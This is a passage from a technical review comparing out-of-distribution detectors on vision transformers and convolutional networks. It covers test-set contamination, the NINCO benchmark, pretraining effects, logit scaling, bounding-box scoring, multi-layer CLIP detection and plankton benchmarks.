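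Images of known classes in an OOD test set can reverse the ranking of two detectors. In a hypothetical test set of 100 images, 40 show a known class. A strong detector accepts 38 of those 40 and 12 of the 60 true OOD images, so its measured FPR is 50%. A weak detector accepts 20 of the 40 and 24 of the 60, so its measured FPR is 44%. On the true OOD images alone, the strong detector's FPR is 20% and the weak detector's is 40%.

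Real results changed in the same direction. On Species, removing the contaminated images lowered the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 on a pretrained ViT-B/16 from 49.5% to 16.3%, while the softmax detector's FPR95 fell less, from 66.2% to 40.7%. On Places, cleaning widened the ViT's lead over a ResNet-50 from 14 to 18 percentage points when both used softmax.

This matters for several comparisons above, because Places, Species, Textures and ImageNet-O are half of the eight sets that Zhao and colleagues used, and SSB-hard is one of OpenOOD's two near-OOD sets. On a set with as many known objects as the SSB-hard sample, even a perfect detector would accept about 40% of the images. But contamination can't explain the collapse of ASH-S, because it also accepted all the handwritten digits on ViT-B/16.

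To avoid the problem, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They took candidate classes from existing datasets and from photography and nature websites. For each candidate, they checked dictionary definitions and biological classifications, and rejected it if any reading of an ImageNet label could cover it. They ruled out the Sumatran orangutan, for instance, because ImageNet labels its orangutan class with the plain word "orangutan" as well as the scientific name of the Bornean species.

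They then inspected every image themselves and removed it if a known object was even partly visible or if they were unsure. Because nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, the screen showed a ViT's top five predictions beside each image. This may favour ViTs a little, because it made the objects that a ViT recognises easier to notice and remove.

### Four networks on NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 11 detectors on a wide range of classifiers. They calculated FPR95 for each of the 64 classes and averaged the results, so every class counts equally. In each cell below, the first number is for a network trained only on ImageNet-1k and the second is for one pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

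| Network | Softmax | Energy | ReAct | Mahalanobis | Best of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 69.5 / 51.9 | 68.1 / 36.9 | 65.8 / 38.5 | 60.0 / 27.5 | 57.1 / 27.5 |
| DeiT3-B | 67.3 / 61.8 | 87.6 / 56.3 | 90.2 / 51.6 | 64.0 / 53.9 | 56.9 / 47.7 |
| SwinV2-B | 69.9 / 51.1 | 72.2 / 40.0 | 68.8 / 37.4 | 63.9 / 62.8 | 60.0 / 37.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 64.7 / 47.2 | 89.1 / 43.3 | 85.9 / 40.5 | 65.8 / 49.6 | 58.6 / 40.5 |

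Without pretraining, the four networks are nearly equal if each uses its best detector, with FPR95 between 56.9% and 60.0%. The last column is optimistic, since nobody could have picked the best detector without seeing the OOD results. Two convolutional EfficientNets had the lowest figures among all 12 networks without pretraining, 53.7% and 54.4%, while a ResNet-50 reached 62.1%. These results give little reason to think that either family has an advantage when both learn from ImageNet-1k alone.

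With pretraining, the networks' results differed more. ViT-B/16 with the Mahalanobis detector was the best combination in the study, at 27.5%, and ConvNeXt-B was 13 points behind. But DeiT3-B, which has the same basic architecture as ViT-B/16, was last of the four. The advantage therefore belongs to a particular ViT, trained with the augreg recipe, and not to Vision Transformers in general. This agrees with Müller and Hein's later finding that augreg features fit the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis detector unusually well. With softmax, ConvNeXt-B did better than ViT-B/16.

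Pretraining also changed which detector worked. On ViT-B/16, it more than halved the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95. On SwinV2-B, it barely changed the Mahalanobis result but reduced ReAct's FPR95 from 68.8% to 37.4%. Testing only the Mahalanobis detector would therefore miss the benefit of pretraining for SwinV2. The later work on feature norms showed that the detector was the reason its result barely improved.

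More accurate networks didn't necessarily detect better. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested four ViT-B/16s that started from CLIP's caption-based pretraining. Two had further training on a large subset of ImageNet-21k before fine-tuning. They were more accurate than the augreg ViT, at 87.2% and 87.0% against 86.0%, but detected worse, with a best FPR95 of 40.1% and 39.1%. Both results came from a detector, or a close variant of it, that uses the angle between an image's features and each class average. The researchers think this suits CLIP because CLIP's own training compares angles. The two CLIP networks without the extra training did worse still, at 49.1% and 53.7%.

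### Blank images and stripes

The detectors that did well on photographs did less well on NINCO's 17 synthetic tests. The test images include plain colours, random stripes and smooth noise. A camera fault or a covered lens could produce some of them.

The ViT-B/16s with ImageNet-21k pretraining passed nearly all the tests. On the version with larger inputs, the Mahalanobis detector passed all 17. ViM did almost as well as Mahalanobis on the NINCO photographs with that network, but it accepted every white image and 46% of the grey ones as in-distribution.

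Without pretraining, the Mahalanobis detector failed four tests on ViT-B/16 and 12 on SwinV2-B, nearly as many as on DeiT3-B. On ConvNeXt-B, it accepted every black, white and grey image, with and without pretraining. Softmax rejected all of those images, but without pretraining it accepted 60.5% of the images with horizontal stripes.

The Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and ViM detectors each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers. Bitterwolf and colleagues found these three detectors trustworthy on plain black, white and grey images only with ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the BiTs and a pretrained EfficientNet. These models include both transformers and convolutional networks, and most had extra pretraining.

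### Classes that the network saw in pretraining

A pretrained network may already have learned about the subject of an OOD image. ImageNet-21k, for example, has classes for cuttlefish, staplers and gramophones. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k replaces the final layer, so the classifier can no longer output "cuttlefish", but its features may still reflect the thousands of labelled examples it learned from. Those features may help it detect cuttlefish images as OOD, while a network without that pretraining doesn't have this help.

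The extra knowledge from pretraining is a real benefit to someone choosing a checkpoint to download. But it makes the test flawed for someone asking whether an architecture can detect things it has never encountered, and even more so if the test compares a pretrained transformer with a convolutional network that wasn't pretrained.

Pretraining data often overlaps with the test sets. CIFAR-100 shares many classes with ImageNet-21k, which may explain part of the advantage of pretrained networks on CIFAR. ImageNet-O, SSB-hard and the benchmark on which ViTs did best in Galil's study all come from ImageNet-21k. In a sample of images from that last benchmark, 38.2% also showed an ImageNet-1k class. In the comparisons by Fort and colleagues and Pinto and colleagues, the convolutional networks had the same pretraining data as the transformers, so overlap alone can't explain why one family did better,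 though it could still favour a network that retains more of what it learned.

NINCO allows a rough check, because 55 of its 64 classes overlap with ImageNet-21k and nine don't. If pretraining helps because the model has already seen the classes, it should help much more on the 55 that overlap. The table gives the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95, first without and then with pretraining.

| Network | Nine classes not in ImageNet-21k | 55 classes in ImageNet-21k |
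|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 56.6 / 31.7 | 60.6 / 26.8 |
| DeiT3-B | 59.3 / 43.0 | 64.8 / 55.7 |
| SwinV2-B | 58.9 / 40.1 | 64.7 / 66.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 59.3 / 31.0 | 66.8 / 52.6 |

Three of the four models gained more on the unfamiliar classes than on the familiar ones, and one of the three, SwinV2-B, got slightly worse on the familiar ones. Only ViT-B/16 gained more on the familiar classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial difference overall, and cautioned that the two groups of classes differ in size and difficulty.

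The split weakens the case for ViT-B/16, however. Its large lead over ConvNeXt-B with this detector comes entirely from the 55 classes that both networks could have seen in pretraining. On the other nine, the two networks were level. The paper calls ViT-B/16 with the Mahalanobis detector the best combination in both groups, but ConvNeXt-B with ViM is ahead in its own figures for the nine classes, at 27.5%. Nine classes are too few to settle which network detects unfamiliar things better.

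Pretraining on a class also did not ensure that the detector would flag it as OOD. A ViT classifier trained on ImageNet-21k identified 92% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals as fur seals. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, which has sea lions but no fur seals, the pretrained ViT-B/16 with the Mahalanobis detector accepted 98% of these images as ID.

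## Detectors meant to work on any architecture

Some of the repairs already described run on both convolutional networks and transformers, provided the user has suitable data. Ranked Activation Shift needs a few unlabelled ID images, AugDelete retrains the final layer on labelled ones, and the normalised Mahalanobis detector of Müller and Hein needs labelled training images of every class. Other researchers tried to build detectors that transfer to any network with little or no adjustment. Their methods avoid the collapse of ASH-S, but their error rates on transformers are still high.

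### Logit scaling

In *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024) keep the ratio from ASH-S and SCALE but use it to multiply the logits instead of the features. For an image with features $z_1, \dots, z_D$ and logits $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_C$, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Add up all the features to get $Q$.
2. Add up the largest 5% of the features to get $Q_{\text{top}}$.
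3. Compute the scaling factor $S = (Q/Q_{\text{top}})^2$.
4. Multiply every logit by $S$ and compute the energy score, $\log \sum_c e^{S \ell_c}$.

A positive factor leaves the order of the logits unchanged, so the method doesn't affect classification. Squaring the ratio ensures that $S$ is never negative, but it also gives opposite sums the same factor. For example, the invented feature vectors (4, 2, 1, 0, −1, −1, −1, −1) and (4, 2, −1, −1, −1, −2, −2, −2) have full sums of 3 and −3, and the top two values of each add up to 6. The ratios are 0.5 and −0.5, so $S$ is 0.25 for both.

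This problem affects only the algorithm as printed. On Vision Transformers, Swin Transformers and MLP-Mixers, Djurisic and colleagues first apply a ReLU to the features they use for the ratio. The positive values in the two example vectors add up to 7 and 6, so the factors become $(7/6)^2 = 1.36$ and 1.

The paper doesn't explain why the ratio should work on these networks. Its argument is based on ResNet-50, where OOD images produce abnormally high activations. The paper justifies the extra ReLU by noting that this step imitates convolutional networks and improves the results.

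Layer normalisation suggests a reason. Gain and bias aside, the normalised values $n_i$ sum to zero, so the positive ones must balance the negative ones:

$$\sum_i \max(n_i, 0) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |n_i|.$$

The full sum is the same for every image, but the sum of the positive values varies. The vectors (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) both sum to zero and have length 2. If only the top value counts as large, the ratio after the ReLU is 2 for the first vector and 1 for the second, which has a single, extreme positive value. Kim and colleagues found more extreme values in OOD images, which would tend to give those images smaller factors. Their gains from zeroing negative features in SCALE's ratio support this.

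Djurisic and colleagues tested logit scaling on the four older OOD sets, using the same eight networks as Zhao and colleagues. The table gives average FPR95. ODIN is again effectively the same as maximum logit, and the fourth column gives results for Zhao and colleagues' optimised shaping function.

| Network | Softmax | ODIN | Optimised shaping | Logit scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.76 | 57.68 | 31.53 | 19.92 |
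| MobileNetV2 | 70.47 | 60.42 | 49.09 | 32.65 |
| ViT-B/16 | 61.74 | 61.24 | 62.01 | 57.31 |
| ViT-L/16 | 65.22 | 64.06 | 68.61 | 65.05 |
| Swin-S | 59.68 | 57.30 | 61.47 | 49.43 |
| Swin-B | 62.79 | 64.36 | 62.96 | 63.97 |
| Mixer-B | 69.36 | 63.05 | 80.23 | 74.80 |
| Mixer-L | 76.01 | 73.17 | 82.59 | 78.01 |

(The paper's own table of all eight networks gives 29.78% for logit scaling on MobileNetV2, but that is the result for iNaturalist alone. The average over the four sets is 32.65%.)

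Logit scaling has a lower FPR95 than the optimised shaping function on every network except Swin-B, although the shaping function has a slightly higher average AUROC, 85.65% against 84.19%. On the six networks without convolutions, logit scaling's average FPR95 is 64.8%, close to the 65.8% for softmax and 63.9% for ODIN. Its large gains are on the two convolutional networks, and on both Mixers it does worse than either softmax or ODIN.

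The scaling factor does carry information on the newer networks. Plain energy averages 74.1% on the same six networks, and multiplying the logits by $S$ improves it on each of them, by 3 to 13 points. But energy is a poor starting score on some of them, notably Mixer-B. Part of the gain may also arise because multiplying the logits by more than 1 widens the gaps between them, which brings energy closer to the maximum logit. Applying the factor directly to the maximum logit would show how much of the gain this explains, but the paper reports no such test.

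Adding ReAct to logit scaling left the FPR95 about the same on ViT-B/16, at 57.59%, and made it 13 points worse on Swin-S, at 61.97%.

Djurisic and colleagues acknowledge the higher false positive rates on non-convolutional networks and attribute them to more complex features, which they say result from global receptive fields and attention. They offer no experiment to support this explanation.

Logit scaling needs no training images or labels, which makes it the least demanding of the methods here. Its one setting is the share of features that counts as large. The recommended 5% comes from trying different values on the same OOD sets used in the results, so the reported figures may be a little optimistic for other images.

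### Bounding boxes around the training features

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, by Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), describes a detector that records the range of values each feature takes on training images and checks whether a new image's features stay within those ranges. It doesn't use ratios or logit scaling, and it can handle negative features because a range can start below zero.

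One range per feature for the whole training set would be far too loose, so the detector uses many small groups of images:

1. Choose the values to monitor. On transformers, these are the outputs of the last encoder block.
2. Within each class, group training images with similar values. The number of groups is the square root of the number of images, or about 36 for an ImageNet class with 1,300.
3. For each group, store the lowest and highest value of every monitored feature. Together these ranges form a box.
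4. Compare a new image with every box of its predicted class. Either count the features that fall outside their ranges or add up the distances by which they do so.
5. Keep the result for the best-fitting box. A high number means OOD.

Suppose a class has two boxes over three features. The first has the ranges 0 to 2, −1 to 1 and 3 to 5, and the second has 4 to 6, 0 to 2 and 1 to 2. An image with features (3, 0.5, 4) falls outside one range of the first box, by a distance of 1, and outside two ranges of the second, by 1 and 2. The first box fits better, so the image scores 1 whether the score is the number of ranges missed or the distance outside them.

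This score depends on the predicted class, which may well be wrong for an unfamiliar image. A second version therefore computes the score for every class and averages the results, weighted by the softmax probabilities. If the image above has a probability of 70% for the predicted class, where it scores 1, and 30% for another class, where it scores 6, its weighted score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5.

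Yahiaoui and colleagues tested the detector on torchvision's ViT-B/16 and Swin-T with OpenOOD's image sets. The table gives FPR95 and includes ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how far the features depart from the training data's main directions of variation.

| Detector | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far | Swin-T, near | Swin-T, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, count | 62.49 | 30.48 | 66.16 | 32.47 |
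| Boxes, distance | 61.15 | 28.93 | 63.38 | 30.82 |
| Boxes, weighted count | 62.52 | 29.09 | 60.13 | 26.65 |
| Boxes, weighted distance | 67.05 | 30.78 | 62.13 | 27.54 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 65.36 | 28.76 | 66.45 | 28.84 |
| ViM | 73.73 | 29.18 | 74.86 | 24.77 |
| GEN | 70.78 | 32.23 | 63.62 | 32.59 |
| Softmax | 81.85 | 51.69 | 71.06 | 49.16 |

The paper calls the method by far the best for near-OOD detection on transformers, based on AUROC, where the weighted count beats the best older detector by 2 points on ViT-B/16 and 4 on Swin-T. Its FPR95 is about 3 points lower on both models, but it still misclassifies three out of five near-OOD images as in-distribution. On far-OOD images, it performs about as well as the relative Mahalanobis detector on ViT-B/16 and slightly worse than ViM on Swin-T.

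Part of the near-OOD error comes from SSB-hard, where many images actually show an ImageNet class. On the cleaner NINCO, the weighted count has an FPR95 of 46.44% on ViT-B/16 and 44.26% on Swin-T. The relative Mahalanobis detector has an FPR95 of 46.20% on NINCO with ViT-B/16, so the weighted count's near-OOD advantage on that model comes entirely from SSB-hard.

Weighting by class probability improved all the Swin-T results but raised the near-OOD FPR95 of the distance version on ViT-B/16 by 6 points. A user would have to pick one of the four versions without knowing which suits the network.

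The detector needs labelled training images to build its boxes. Yahiaoui and colleagues kept the clustering settings from their ResNet experiments and didn't tune them on OpenOOD's validation data, so their test was stricter than the one many detectors get. They didn't test an MLP-Mixer.

### Reading more than the last layer

All the methods so far in this section take their transformer features from the end of the network. Training shapes those features to separate the known classes, so they may lose details of texture or layout that would reveal an OOD image. Earlier layers may still hold them.

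The bounding-box experiments give some support for this on convolutional networks. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, adding the last three convolutional layers in each part of the network to the penultimate features raised far-OOD AUROC from 83.48% to 90.01% but lowered near-OOD AUROC from 79.62% to 77.05%. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute the drop to near-OOD images having low-level details similar to those of the training data. Features from earlier layers may help distinguish photographs from handwritten digits but only add noise when distinguishing one kind of animal from another.

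*Mysteries of the Deep*, by Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), makes the case for transformers. It deals mainly with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, which can classify images without any training on the classes in question. The detector works as follows:

1. Write a caption for each ID class, such as "a photo of a dog", and convert it into a vector with CLIP's text encoder.
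2. Take the image's vector at several layers and pass each one through the projection that CLIP normally applies to the last.
3. At each layer, compare the image with every caption, apply softmax to the similarities, and keep the highest value.
4. Average these values over a chosen set of layers that always includes the last. A low average means OOD.

To choose the layers, the method computes the average score of many unlabelled ID images for each candidate set and sorts the scores into a histogram. If $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$, the method picks the set with the lowest entropy,

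$$H = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b.$$

With four bins, a set of layers whose ID scores are spread evenly over all of them has an entropy of 1.39, and a set whose scores are split equally between two bins has an entropy of 0.69. The second set would be chosen because its ID scores are more concentrated. Low entropy is only an indirect guide to detection, since a set that gave every image the same score would have an entropy of zero but couldn't distinguish ID from OOD images.

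Still, the rule worked on average. With ImageNet as the ID data and the four older OOD sets, using several layers lowered the average FPR95 on CLIP's ViT-B/16 from 42.27% to 30.70%. FPR95 fell from 57.34% to 25.51% on Textures but rose from 37.41% to 45.58% on the scene photographs of SUN. On the larger ViT-L/14, the average barely changed, from 37.16% to 37.09%.

Near-OOD detection improved too, unlike in the ResNet-18 experiment. FPR95 fell from 79.69% to 66.74% on NINCO and from 90.47% to 82.80% on SSB-hard. The bounding-box detector still has a much lower FPR95 on NINCO, 43% to 54%, but on SSB-hard it is only 1 to 4 points lower, even though it was tested on a ViT-B/16 trained for ImageNet classification and CLIP was not trained for that task. The method needs only class names and unlabelled ID images, and uses no OOD images to choose the layers.

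Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that combining layers changed results very little for ordinary supervised Vision Transformers, which most comparisons in this field use. They attribute this to redundancy between layers and to early layers that assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes. But they obtained those probabilities by applying the network's final classification layer to intermediate features, which it was never trained to classify, so the nearly equal probabilities don't prove that the features lack information about OOD images. The later trajectory detector, which learns how features normally change between layers, improved results on several supervised transformers.

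A second method, *X-Mahalanobis* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), calculates a weight for each layer of a pretrained transformer, combines the layers' features using those weights, and applies the Mahalanobis distance to the result. It bypasses the final classification layer, so the early layers don't have to produce sensible class probabilities. Wei and colleagues report better detection than existing methods both with and without fine-tuning, including on datasets where some classes have far fewer images than others. The fine-tuned version needs ID training data and adjusts only a small part of the network.

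Neither study covers MLP-Mixers. Meza De la Jara and colleagues tested transformers and CLIP's ResNets, and X-Mahalanobis is designed for transformers. Among the detectors in this section, only logit scaling has results on Mixers, where it classifies about three quarters of OOD images as in-distribution.

### Nine networks on plankton images

Nearly all these results use ImageNet or CIFAR, and most use downloaded checkpoints with different training histories. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) trained eight convolutional networks and one Vision Transformer from scratch on images from a marine monitoring site and tested 22 post-hoc detectors on these networks.

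The ID data consist of 54 categories of plankton that matter for monitoring, such as jellyfish that can clog a power plant's cooling system. Another 26 categories of less important plankton serve as near-OOD images. One far-OOD group contains bubbles, particles and body fragments from the same collection of images, and the other contains standard datasets such as handwritten digits and Places365. The bubbles and particles are a useful test because they resemble what the camera will record, whereas a detector could flag a photograph of a kitchen just because it doesn't look like an underwater image.

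Han and colleagues found that the performance of ReAct, ASH and GradNorm depended strongly on the choice of network, while the nearest-neighbour detector and ViM varied less. ViM did best overall, especially on far-OOD images. GradNorm measures the gradient that training the network to give every class equal probability for an image would produce. In its usual form, it multiplies the total size of the features by the distance of the softmax probabilities from equality, so it too is sensitive to how a network scales its features and logits.

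All nine networks were trained with the same recipe, which avoids the differences in pretraining that complicate most comparisons. But the recipe, 100 epochs of stochastic gradient descent with a high initial learning rate, is typical of convolutional networks, and Vision Transformers often train poorly that way on limited data. The study also included only one transformer, so its results are weak evidence about transformers in general.

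The study's main ranking also needs care because it uses each detector's result on the network that suited it best. This hides how much a detector's performance depends on the network, which the architecture comparison shows. Someone who has already chosen a network could get much worse results from a detector that ranks well.

A detector's results on one Vision Transformer may not carry over to another. In the figures that Yahiaoui and colleagues list for torchvision's checkpoints, GradNorm has a far-OOD FPR95 of 92.65% on ViT-B/16 and 96.61% on Swin-T, with AUROCs below 50%. Yet *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) found GradNorm consistently competitive on Vision Transformers when the OOD images differed strongly from the training data.

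*ICONIC-444* (2026) introduced a controlled dataset of 3.1 million industrial images in 444 classes, designed to keep ID objects out of the OOD sets. It tested post-hoc detectors on several architectures and found that robust detection remains unsolved even for OOD images that seem simple.
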